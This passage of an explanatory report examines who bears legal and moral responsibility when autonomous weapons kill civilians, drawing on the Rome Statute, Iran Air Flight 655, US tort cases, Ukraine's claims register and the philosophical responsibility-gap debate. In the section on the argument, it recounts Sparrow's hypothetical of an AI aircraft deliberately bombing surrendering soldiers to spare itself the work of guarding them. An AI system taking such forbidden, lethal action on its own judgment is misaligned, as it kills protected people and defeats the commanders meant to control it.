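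The more likely case lies between these two. Suppose the colonel estimates that one truck in twenty is civilian, so each drone has a 5 percent chance of hitting a civilian truck. If sixty drones pick their trucks independently, the chance of at least one such hit is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, and the average number of such hits is three. A defence lawyer would describe this as sixty attacks, each probably lawful, while a prosecutor would describe it as one attack that was almost certain to hit civilians. Article 30 does not specify which way to count, and that could decide whether the colonel knew civilians would be hit or only took a risk.

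Even near-certainty might not be enough for a conviction. The colonel could argue that the attack was directed at the army's trucks and that the bakery's truck was incidental damage. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the harm was clearly excessive, which would be difficult with three civilian trucks against 57 loads of ammunition. If half the trucks in the town were civilian, the drones would destroy about thirty of them, and the charges of attacking civilians and causing excessive harm would both be much stronger.

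A second launch would be easier to judge. If photographs from the first night show burnt bakery trucks and the colonel repeats the order unchanged, the colonel can no longer plead ignorance of what the drones attack.

Other people in the chain may be guilty even if the colonel is not. A staff officer who knew about the bakery, wanted it destroyed and left it out of the briefing could be liable for using the colonel to commit the crime. Article 25 covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is guilty. The soldiers who launched the drones would probably not be liable if they had no reason to suspect anything. The official who fielded the drones would probably not be either, unless he or she knew of a defect and concealed it.

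The criminal liability of the general above the colonel depends on the colonel's guilt. If the colonel knowingly attacked civilians and the general should have known, Article 28 applies. If the colonel was only reckless, there was probably no crime in the ICC's view, and the general is not liable for failing to prevent one. Both could still face disciplinary action if, for example, standing orders required a reconnaissance flight in the hour before launch and neither had insisted on it.

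### Which courts could try them

A state can try its own soldiers wherever they fight, in military or ordinary courts. Under Articles 12 and 13 of the Rome Statute, the ICC generally has jurisdiction over war crimes only if they were committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's nationals. A non-member can also accept its jurisdiction by declaration, and the UN Security Council can refer a situation to it regardless of membership.

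| Forces | Can the ICC try them for war crimes? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| United States (not a member) | Yes, for crimes on the territory of a member, such as Afghanistan | No jurisdiction in Iran unless Iran accepts it or the Security Council refers the case |
| Russia (not a member) | Yes, for crimes in Ukraine | Russia does not hand over suspects |
| Ukraine (member since 1 January 2025) | Disputed | Ukraine declined jurisdiction over war crimes by its nationals for seven years |
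| Israel (not a member) | Yes, for crimes in Gaza and the West Bank, because Palestine is a member | Israel rejects the court's jurisdiction |

Before joining the International Criminal Court, Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory, including those by Ukrainian forces. On joining, it used Article 124 of the Rome Statute to exclude war crimes by Ukrainians from that jurisdiction for seven years, and lawyers disagree about whether this overrides the earlier declarations. If the exclusion holds, the court could try a Russian colonel who sent drones into a Ukrainian town, but a Ukrainian colonel who gave the same order could be tried only in a national court.

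The ICC is willing to pursue commanders over long-range strikes. In March 2024 it issued arrest warrants for two Russian officers, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid. It does not try people in their absence, so neither man can stand trial until he is in custody. Ukrainian courts do try people in their absence, and they have also convicted captured Russian soldiers who were present at their trials.

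The ICC does not take every case within its jurisdiction. Under Article 17, it must leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating or has genuinely decided not to prosecute, unless that state is shielding the suspect. It must also reject cases that are not grave enough. The Kunduz and Kabul strikes both took place in Afghanistan, a member state, but in 2021 the ICC's prosecutor announced that his investigation there would focus on the Taliban and the Islamic State rather than on US forces.

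Courts in other countries can sometimes hear these cases. The Geneva Conventions oblige every party to search for people of any nationality suspected of grave breaches and either try them or hand them over. In practice, the suspect has to travel within reach of the police, and serving ministers and heads of state can usually claim immunity.

The ICC is the least likely venue for a trial over Minab. Iran signed the Rome Statute but has not ratified it, the United States is not a member, and Washington could veto a Security Council referral. Iran could still accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but that would also expose its own forces to investigation. Without a declaration, any trial would have to take place in Iran, which does not have the suspects; in a third country that arrested one; or in the United States, where the Pentagon has yet to publish its inquiry.

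## What states and manufacturers owe the victims

A state can owe compensation for a strike even when none of its soldiers committed a crime. Even if the colonel whose sixty drones burned the bakery's truck made an honest mistake, the driver's family may have lost a parent and an income. Some of the law supports their claim, but they would struggle to find a court that could order anyone to pay.

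### Attribution, breach and reparation

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and must then repair the harm.

*Attribution* is simple when an army uses its own weapons. Article 4 treats the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, as the conduct of the state. Malik and colleagues, who write about autonomous cyber weapons, point out that scholars more often turn to Article 8, which covers people outside the state's organs who act under the state's direction or control. That test is much harder to meet. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that even financing and equipping a rebel force and selecting its targets was not enough. The colonel's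 drones don't have to meet this test because the army launched them. The state answers for the result even if the colonel disobeyed orders.

Whether there is a *breach* depends on the rule. The articles contain no general requirement of intent or negligence, but a particular rule may set its own standard. The duty to verify targets, for example, requires a state to do everything feasible, so a state can breach it even if every officer involved sincerely believed that the target was military. The failure to correct the database entry behind the Minab strike was probably such a breach, whoever was to blame.

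*Reparation* means restoring what was lost, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology. The state could replace the bakery's truck, pay the driver's family and admit the mistake. But it generally owes reparation to the victims' state, not directly to the victims. The family depends on its own government to make the claim, and that government needs either a tribunal whose jurisdiction the other state has accepted or something to bargain with.

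### When a weapon fails despite every precaution

Suppose an army tests a drone thoroughly, restricts it to an empty military road and checks the road an hour before launch. A memory fault then sends the drone into a furniture van two kilometres away. Lawyers can argue either way about whether the state has breached humanitarian law.

On one view, this was an accident. Humanitarian law prohibits directing attacks at civilians and requires feasible precautions. The army directed its attack at military trucks and did everything feasible, so it broke neither rule. The drone was like an artillery shell with a defective fin, and armies do not treat every stray shell as a violation.

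On the other view, the army's conduct includes everything its weapon does after launch. When the drone attacked a civilian van, the state attacked it, and state responsibility doesn't generally depend on fault. If it did, a state could reduce its liability by automating, because a tribunal could examine a pilot's reasons for choosing the van but might have no decision to examine if software chose it.

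The accident view fits the wording of the rules better. A pilot's reasonable mistake is usually not a breach, and it would be odd to hold the same army to a stricter standard because a program made the mistake. But this view excuses only failures that the army could not have foreseen. Once a memory fault has made one drone leave the road, if the army launches again without a repair, the same failure is foreseeable and no longer counts as an accident.

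A tribunal can also infer carelessness from a pattern. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft that were supposed to bomb an airport in Mekele, Ethiopia, dropped cluster bombs around a school. In 2004 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. It did not accept that Eritrea had deliberately attacked civilians, but it doubted that two sorties in a row would go astray by chance. The same reasoning would suit drones that share software, since a fault in the program is likely to recur.

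The driver's family would still need evidence that only the army has, such as the test results and the record of earlier failures. A tribunal could require the state to show what precautions it took, and rule against it if it refused.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The best-known case of a state paying for a computer-assisted misidentification is that of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

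The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and recorded the data. US Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later compared the recordings with the crew's recollections. According to the recordings, the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting an identification code of the kind civil aircraft use.

The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. One operator reported a code associated with Iran's F-14s, probably because he had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield after the airliner had flown on, and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Others called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. A sailor checked a timetable of commercial flights but missed this one. The ship sent several radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Captain Will Rogers gave the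 order to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat.

The displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens showed an aircraft's position and course, but its altitude appeared only as a number on a smaller display, which didn't show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. One later explanation is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number, and that the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the Navy aircraft's descent instead of the airliner's altitude.

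Fogarty concluded that the Aegis system aboard the *Vincennes* had worked as designed and that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The computer had recorded the aircraft's altitude and code correctly. The captain of the *Sides*, a US frigate in the area, followed the same aircraft on radar and judged that it was not a threat. In the 2003 Patriot case, by contrast, the crew believed a computer that had wrongly classified a British jet as a missile.

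### A payment without an admission

The United States treated compensation as a humanitarian gesture. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld noted in a 1992 court opinion that the estates of the dead had received money, but that Washington had avoided admitting wrongdoing for diplomatic reasons. Lawyers call such a payment *ex gratia*, "as a favour".

Iran sued the United States at the ICJ in 1989, seeking a legal ruling. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It did not accept legal liability, and Iran dropped the case.

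A voluntary payment can reach a family faster than a court judgment, and the family doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law. But the family has no right to the payment, the paying state sets the amount, and no independent body establishes what happened. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military paid $6,000 in condolence money for each person killed. The United States paid fifty times as much for each wage earner killed on Flight 655, probably in part because Iran had a case pending at the ICJ.

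Iran would find it harder to bring such a case over Minab. In its 1989 case, it relied on aviation treaties, which do not cover a school, and on a 1955 treaty of friendship from which the United States withdrew in 2018. Unless the United States consents, Iran has no obvious international court in which to claim compensation, however strong its evidence of a breach.

### Why the families lost in US courts

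Relatives also sued in the United States. In *Nejad v. United States*, the families of four passengers sued the government and 12 defence contractors in U.S. District Court and lost. Other families accused the Navy of operating the ship negligently and the makers of Aegis of designing it badly. They also lost, in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

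The judges rejected the government's argument that courts may not examine any military decisions. They cited a 1900 case in which the Supreme Court ordered the Navy to return two Spanish fishing boats it had seized in wartime. They added that a claim for money interferes less with the executive than an order to change how it fights.

The families lost because people can sue the government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits but excludes claims that arise from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court held that a significant series of armed clashes was enough to count as a time of war. The exclusion applied whether or not the crew had been careful, and whether the missiles were "smart" or "dumb". It would have covered even a deliberate attack on an airliner,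 if the attack served a military purpose.

The court gave three reasons for this rule. First, Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in combat. Second, war harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only those hurt by negligence. Third, few Americans would want to punish their own forces for injuries those forces caused while defending themselves. The second reason is the weakest, because a large number of victims does not justify paying none of them. The same exclusion would probably bar claims by families from Minab, since the 2026 war was far larger than the clashes of 1988.

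The manufacturers had no sovereign immunity, but the court protected them too. It held that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would create one indirectly. The court counted the airliner's passengers among those people, partly because the plane "failed to communicate its civilian status" to the crew. This is hard to accept because the ship's recordings contained the civil code the plane was transmitting.

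### What protects contractors now

American contractors also rely on a defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required one that opened outward. The court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier had warned the government of the dangers.

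In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* to narrow contractors' protection from lawsuits over their conduct in war zones. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, suffered brain injuries in 2016 when a suicide bomber attacked Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, and the Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. Lower courts had rejected Hencely's suit because it arose from combat. The Supreme Court disagreed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. Under the ruling, a wartime setting protects a contractor only if the conduct at issue can fairly count as the military's own.

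This could matter for targeting software. In *Boyle*, the court gave the example of an air conditioner where the government specifies the cooling power but not the construction. A supplier who leaves out a safety feature gets no protection, because the contract did not prevent the supplier from including it. If the Pentagon orders a program that must find 95 percent of army trucks, and the company trains it on pictures with hardly any civilian vehicles, the government has specified the result and left the method to the company, as with the air conditioner. If the Pentagon instead approved that training set after the company had warned it about the likely errors, the company would have a strong defence. The rule therefore gives manufacturers a reason to tell the military about their products' faults, which is useful even if no victim ever wins a case.

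A foreign family would still have a difficult case. Fluor was supposed to help keep people on the base safe, whereas the bakery's driver was in the path of an attack. *Koohi* is a separate obstacle because it held that nobody owes a duty of care in that situation, and the military still makes the decision to fire. The family would also have to prove that the software was defective. Palantir, for example, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in Minab, and relatives there have no access to the records they could use to check this.

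European law offers victims no easier way. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. But Article 2(3) exempts systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company is responsible for them. If a maker also sells a recognition program to traffic authorities, the Act still covers the program, but not an army's use of it. Because of the exemption, the Act's record-keeping rules will not produce the evidence victims need. The exemption does not take money away from them, since the Act is a safety law and has no compensation fund. Malik and colleagues note that the EU's rules for online platforms also leave out state actors.

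### Crootof's war torts

Crootof's 2016 article *War Torts* describes a hypothetical case in which an autonomous weapon sinks a cruise ship and nobody is criminally liable. Crootof proposes that the state should pay for such harm without proof of anyone's fault. Many countries already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities under tort law, which covers civil wrongs. A company that blasts rock with explosives pays for a neighbour's broken wall however careful it was, because it chose the risk and profits from it. Crootof argues that states that use unpredictable weapons should be liable in the same way.

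The 2016 version covers serious violations of humanitarian law, so a state could still argue that a pure malfunction was not a violation. A second article, also called *War Torts* (2022), would make states pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks too, whatever the weapon. The furniture van's owner would then receive compensation whether or not a malfunction counts as a violation.

States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for any damage it causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million. This precedent has limited weight for weapons, because satellites rarely cause such damage, while armies use weapons every day and intend them to destroy things.

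States would have to agree to the scheme, and those with the most autonomous weapons have the least reason to. This probably rules out a treaty for now. A single state could still adopt the rule for its own forces by statute, and a rich country confident in its weapons could afford to.

Compensation may also be too weak a deterrent. At $300,000 per death, the higher rate for Flight 655, a thousand wrongful deaths would cost $300 million, about half a percent of the $54 billion that the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare group. States could come to treat the payments as a routine expense or offer them in place of trials. Crootof intends the payments to complement criminal law, but a payment scheme does not guarantee that prosecutors will bring charges.

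If a rule covered only autonomous weapons, an army might avoid the payments by using unguided artillery that kills more civilians, or by insisting that a drone was only semi-autonomous because a pilot had once marked a target. Covering all weapons, as the 2022 article suggests, would remove the incentive to do either, but it would also multiply the cost and make states even less likely to agree.

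### Ukraine's register and claims commission

Ukraine's allies are building the most ambitious current system for compensating war victims, although it covers only harm caused by Russia. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, set up in 2023 under the Council of Europe, collects claims and evidence. It has gradually opened categories of claims since April 2024, ranging from torture to lost property. The Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026) lists lost access to healthcare and education among the last categories, which had opened by 30 September 2026.

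Individuals and businesses can file claims through Diia, Ukraine's government app. The register had received 195,000 claims by the end of September (Powers, 2026, *Europe's compensation register for Russia's victims in Ukraine now fully operational*) and 210,000 by 21 November (Cunningham, 2026, *Ukrainians counting the cost of war*).

An International Claims Commission, not the register, is meant to decide claims, but it does not exist yet. Its founding convention opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025, and 39 states and the EU have signed it. To take effect, the convention needs 25 ratifications and must also meet a funding condition. Only ten parties had ratified it by 1 October 2026, and about ten more had told Ukraine that they planned to do so soon, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine* (2026). Kostenko reported later that month that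 the German parliament had approved the convention. Even if all of these countries ratify, the total will still be several short of 25.

The families of the three people who died at the Zaporizhzhia filling station could file claims. They should not have to establish whether the drone malfunctioned when it hit a wall, or whether software or a person chose the target. The register records damage from Russia's aggression, and the drone would not have been over the city without the invasion. This approach avoids most of the difficulties with autonomous weapons, but it works only against a state whose whole war is unlawful. The American Society of International Law explains that the commission will cover damage in all of Ukraine's internationally recognised territory. That includes Crimea, but a family there whose car was hit by a Ukrainian test drone would have no claim, because Russia did not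 cause the damage.

Nobody has settled where the money will come from. The convention refers only to a possible compensation fund. Powers reports that members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly have proposed using some €200 billion in frozen Russian assets, which other plans for helping Ukraine also depend on. The World Bank puts the cost of reconstruction at $588 billion, more than twice as much. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission paid out about $52 billion from Iraq's oil revenue. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to pay, but Russia can veto any such order against itself. Until someone provides the money, an award from the new commission would establish what Russia owes a family, but the family would not be paid.

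### Lawsuits over chips in Russian weapons

Some Ukrainians have sued companies whose products ended up in Russian weapons. *Major US Chipmakers Face Dallas Lawsuit for Allegedly Powering Russian Missile Attacks* (Kohanets, 2025) reports that plaintiffs filed five suits in Dallas on 10 December 2025 against the chip makers Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics. In their complaint, quoted by The Texas Lawbook, they allege that the companies had "extensive notice" that others were diverting their chips to Russia and Iran and failed to take reasonable measures against it. They do not allege that the companies sold to the Russian army.

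The companies had the cases moved to federal court in February 2026 and, at a hearing on 19 May, asked Judge Sidney Fitzwater to dismiss them. According to Curriden (2026), in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*, the lawyer for Texas Instruments argued that the plaintiffs had not linked any company's chips to the attacks that hurt them. Investigators had found chips from many manufacturers in these weapons, which he said weakened the link further. He also argued that the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline, but their lawyers replied that war suspends it. Intel's lawyer argued that federal export law leaves no room for state negligence claims.

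The most serious of these problems is linking a chip to an attack, because an explosion often destroys the evidence. Intel's argument looks weaker after *Hencely*, in which the Supreme Court required a real conflict between federal and state law. A company can obey export rules and also screen its distributors more carefully than the rules require. When Fitzwater asked how a court would know what ordinary care is, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." Fitzwater promised a ruling within weeks, but none appears to have followed.

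A newer suit in New York, *Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti*, concerns communications equipment. Littler's *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* describes the plaintiffs as Ukrainian civilians who say that Russian drone attacks injured or displaced them, and that Ubiquiti's networking products supported the Russian command network. The plaintiffs may find it easier to show that Russian units used the products than to connect the products to a particular drone.

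Nvidia is not a defendant in the Texas cases. Its module in the Zaporizhzhia drones would be easier to trace than most chips, but the victims' families would still have to prove that Nvidia itself failed to take reasonable care.

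## Whether autonomous weapons leave no one to blame

A state can compensate a family without anyone deciding who was at fault. Many families will still want to know who was to blame, and some philosophers think that with autonomous weapons there may be no one to blame.

Suppose an army wants to destroy rocket launchers that its enemy moves at night along a forest road. Its drone recognises launchers by their heat. In months of trials, one attack in 200 hit a civilian vehicle, compared with one in 50 when pilots chose the targets. The defence ministry allows one in 100, so it approved the drone. A major's scouts watch the road for two nights and see no civilians. The major confines the drone to that road for two hours and launches it. Jamming then cuts the link. A beekeeper, who moves hives at night while the bees are inside, turns onto the road. The software, which nobody had thought to test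 on beehives, classifies the rows of warm boxes as launch tubes, and the drone kills the beekeeper.

### The argument step by step

1. A person deserves blame for a killing only if that person had control over it and could foresee it.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, it can happen that no person controlled or foresaw that particular killing.
3. The weapon itself cannot deserve blame.
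4. Some killings by autonomous weapons therefore leave no one to blame.
5. War is permissible only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes.
6. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Matthias argued for the first four steps in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerned learning machines in general. Sparrow applied them to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and added the last two.

Matthias argues that people who use an ordinary machine as its manual describes accept responsibility for the result. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Responsibility can't be assigned this way for a machine that keeps learning, because no one can write a manual that states what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an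 hour. Neural networks pose a related problem even if they stop learning before anyone uses them, because engineers can test a network with examples but can't look inside it to see what it has failed to learn. The army could not have discovered by inspecting its drone that it confused hives with launch tubes.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps to avoid having to guard them. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers of the risk, or if the machine has learned to choose in ways they could not predict, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who launched the aircraft is not responsible either, because the officer did not control its choice. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough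 to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to bear responsibility themselves.

Sparrow's argument is about machines far more independent than those in use in 2007. He considered the weapons of that time similar to long-range artillery, and an officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target. The beekeeper's drone has no reasons or desires of its own, so it is much more like a shell than like Sparrow's aircraft. If the argument applies to today's drones, it must be for the reasons Matthias gives about control and foresight.

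### Control over the launch and over the killing

The major controlled whether the drone flew, though not which truck it attacked. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether their autonomous weapons do harm, and argues that they can be responsible because they are in command.

A driver who closes his eyes for ten seconds in a village street can't control whom he hits, but we still blame him because he gave up control knowing that it was dangerous. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make a similar point about child soldiers. They hold Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a deadly task to someone who isn't competent to perform it is negligent, like giving a learner driver the car keys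 and staying at home.

These comparisons support blaming a commander who launches an unsuitable weapon, but they are less convincing as a reason to blame the major, who used a tested drone within strict limits. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, describe a driver whose wheel comes off even though she has her car checked regularly. She also chose to drive, but she isn't to blame for the crash. The major is more like her than like the driver with closed eyes.

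Real commanders may resemble her less often. *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* argues that few, if any, civilian deaths in US drone strikes are honest mistakes of the kind that excuse the people involved. According to the paper, the US military's structure distorts what its members know, and the killings often reflect a relative disregard for civilians' safety. Not knowing excuses only people who made a reasonable effort to find out, so someone investigating the beekeeper's death should ask why the scouts watched for only two nights and whether anyone found out which farmers use the road.

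### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Nobody foresaw the beekeeper's death, but the trials showed that about one attack in 200 would hit something civilian. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) argues that programmers can predict a weapon's overall behaviour and control when and how it learns, and that this is enough to make them responsible.

Matthias anticipated this objection in a footnote. Even if 97 percent of lifts run within one percent of their best performance, he writes, this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to determine who is responsible. But responsibility depends on whether the risk was reasonable, which we can judge without a guarantee against errors. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, and none of them knows who the victim will be, yet knowing the danger is enough to make them blameworthy.

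The major also needs reason to think that the error rate from the trials applies to this road. Recognition software often does worse in unfamiliar places, as the TNO experiments with vehicle detectors showed. If the army ran its trials in a desert but launched the drone in a forest, the major wouldn't know the real error rate, and launching would be more like driving with closed eyes.

### Failure rates that an army may accept

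If the trial figure does apply, someone has to judge whether one wrong attack in 200 is acceptable. Simpson and Müller approach this as engineers would. A bridge has to withstand specified loads and weather. The builder or inspector may be at fault if it collapses within those limits, and a driver may be if an overloaded truck brings it down. If it falls in a flood that occurs once in 300 years, possibly nobody is at fault, because building every bridge to survive such a flood would waste money needed elsewhere. For drugs, the standard is a permitted rate of side effects. If an anti-malarial may cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, a single case doesn't show that anyone did wrong, though the company may still owe that patient compensation.

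For weapons, Simpson and Müller would have public authorities set the required reliability, engineers build to it and commanders stay within the approved uses. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all do their part, a civilian's death may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller therefore accept that a gap in blame can exist, but deny that it makes the weapon impermissible.

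They set two conditions. The weapon must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. The drone seems to meet the first condition, with one wrong attack in 200 compared with one in 50 for the all-human force. It fails the second if a cheap additional camera would have cut its errors to one in 400, and the ministry is then to blame for approving it too soon.

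Even the first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because it depends on the risk to each person on the road, not the risk per attack. If drones are so cheap that the army carries out five times as many attacks, an error in one attack out of 200 results in 25 percent more civilian victims than when pilots made an error in one out of 50.

The average can also hide the fact that risk has shifted from some people to others. Simpson and Müller discuss a policy that would cut expected deaths in a population of 20 million from 40 to 11, but only by raising the risk for one million people from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100,000. They find it objectionable, even though a fairer policy would leave 20 dead, because the people at greater risk have no reason of their own to accept it. The drone makes fewer mistakes overall, but it may similarly put beekeepers at greater risk, because a pilot might have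 recognised the hives. By Simpson and Müller's standard, the ministry should know which civilians the drone endangers more than a pilot would, as well as how many it endangers in total.

Bo objects to this kind of comparison altogether. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller had argued that accountability gaps matter only if they are larger than those in armies that use only human soldiers. Bo replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that the two gaps can't be cleanly separated because soldiers themselves increasingly rely on targeting software. This is a good reason not to treat the pilots' error rate of one in 50 as an acceptable standard, but it doesn't show that the ministry should have kept using pilots who made four times as many mistakes.

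### Blaming the drone

If nobody involved did anything wrong, only the drone is left to blame. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if punishing them would, and that punishment requires the capacity to suffer. A drone doesn't suffer when an army scraps it. If machines could suffer in a way that mattered morally, losing one in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, and the army would lose its main reason for sending machines instead of soldiers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's position, but it discusses sophisticated artificial intelligence rather than a classifier connected to a thermal camera.

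*What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". On that view, the drone decided nothing, and the beekeeper's death resulted entirely from human decisions about training, testing and launching it. This describes today's drones better than Sparrow's account does. But people can make every decision without making a wrong one, so there may still be no one to blame.

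### Whether someone has to answer for every death

Sparrow gives several reasons for thinking that someone must take responsibility for deaths in war. Killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. And if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, courts can't try them, which would make wars more brutal.

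Sparrow accepts, however, that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave no one responsible for wrongful killings, but the argument's fourth step shows only that no one is responsible for *some* of them. If investigators could trace 19 out of 20 wrongful killings by drones to a person's fault, the drones would not violate Sparrow's rule.

The argument also shifts from blaming someone for a death to having someone answer for it. The drug company in Simpson and Müller's example answers for its product by paying, although it did nothing wrong. The army could likewise tell the beekeeper's family who ordered the attack, what the software mistook the hives for and what the army has changed since. It could also pay them without admitting fault. That would give relatives much of what Sparrow says they are owed, even if nobody deserves blame.

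The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that the gaps need not be a problem. A reply to Königs in Oxford University's research archive objects that calling something a "gap" already implies that it should concern us. This objection is mainly about the word, since Königs could use another one and still ask what harm the gaps do. A better answer is the practical one that if nobody ever faces consequences, ministries and manufacturers have less reason to prevent further deaths.

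In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. If the defence minister signed such a declaration, the family would have someone to hold to account, and the minister would have a strong reason to demand better trials of the weapons. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make the minister guilty, so the proposal doesn't provide anyone who deserves punishment for the death.

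Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons are also wrong because using them shows no respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that autonomous weapons don't differ from widely accepted weapons in this way. Artillery crews, for example, routinely kill people they never see.

### Several small faults

According to *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a true gap exists only when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still attacked unlawfully. The beekeeper's case would not meet that condition if a few facts were different. Suppose an engineer left farm vehicles out of the training images to meet a deadline. A tester noticed odd results with warm cargo but recorded them as minor. An official approved the drone without reading that page, and the major cut the scouts' watch from four nights to two. None of these lapses would have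 been enough on its own to kill the beekeeper.

There is no gap in responsibility here, because four people were at fault, but each can blame the others. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, describes how this works in practice. Designers say they built only an early framework, quality checkers say the system met its requirements, managers say they relied on experts, and operators say the system acted on its own. The Minab strike is a real example of the same pattern, involving an outdated database, an analyst's note that led to no action, and commanders who reportedly ignored warnings.

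Four parties can share responsibility without each bearing only a small part of it. The tester deserves full blame for burying the warning, whatever the engineer did, but not the blame due to someone who set out to kill a beekeeper. The ministry can also be at fault as an institution for letting officials approve weapons without reading the test results.

Longo also describes a gap in explanation, in which nobody can tell the victims why the system acted as it did. This gap can exist even if the culprits are known. The engineer might admit to leaving out farm vehicles and still be unable to explain why the network classified hives as launch tubes.

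### The nearest person

An inquiry sometimes blames the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them, and found that responsibility may fall on a person who had little control over the system. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone, as EPIC summarises the idea, protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

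Suppose a sergeant was watching the drone's video before the jamming began. The truck was visible for four seconds as a bright smudge, and the sergeant did not abort the attack. An inquiry that only reprimanded the sergeant would end without examining the training images or the test report. The Army inquiry into the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 came close to this when it recommended reprimanding an officer whose crews had followed their training.

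The Army's mistake in such a case is the opposite of a responsibility gap, because it blames someone who couldn't have prevented the attack. Someone who fears gaps may want there always to be a person to blame, and the easiest way to ensure this is to put a sergeant in front of a screen. But if the sergeant can't see enough or react fast enough to prevent an attack, this only provides someone to blame and doesn't make anyone safer.

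### Six drones instead of one

A swarm makes a true gap more likely, because it can fail in ways that none of its drones would alone. Suppose the major sends six drones that share what they detect. One rates the hives as a possible launcher, just below the threshold for attack. A second receives that rating, raises its own and sends it back. Both ratings are now above the threshold, although the two drones have only seen the same warm boxes and each passed its individual tests. Matthias gives a similar example of 16 lifts in a 90-floor building, which nobody can supervise in real time because the system involves too many variables and changes too fast.

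Using many drones can also make harm easier to foresee. The colonel's sixty drones were almost certain to hit at least one civilian truck, so a commander who launched that many could hardly claim the harm was unexpected, even without knowing which truck would be hit.

Swarms also increase the number of people and companies that contribute to an attack. One company may have written the recognition software and another the rules for sharing detections, and each can say that its own part worked as specified. The sergeant, who now supervises six drones on a combined display, sees less of each drone's video and has less time to react, but is still the person closest to the attack when an inquiry begins.

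### Whom the public blames

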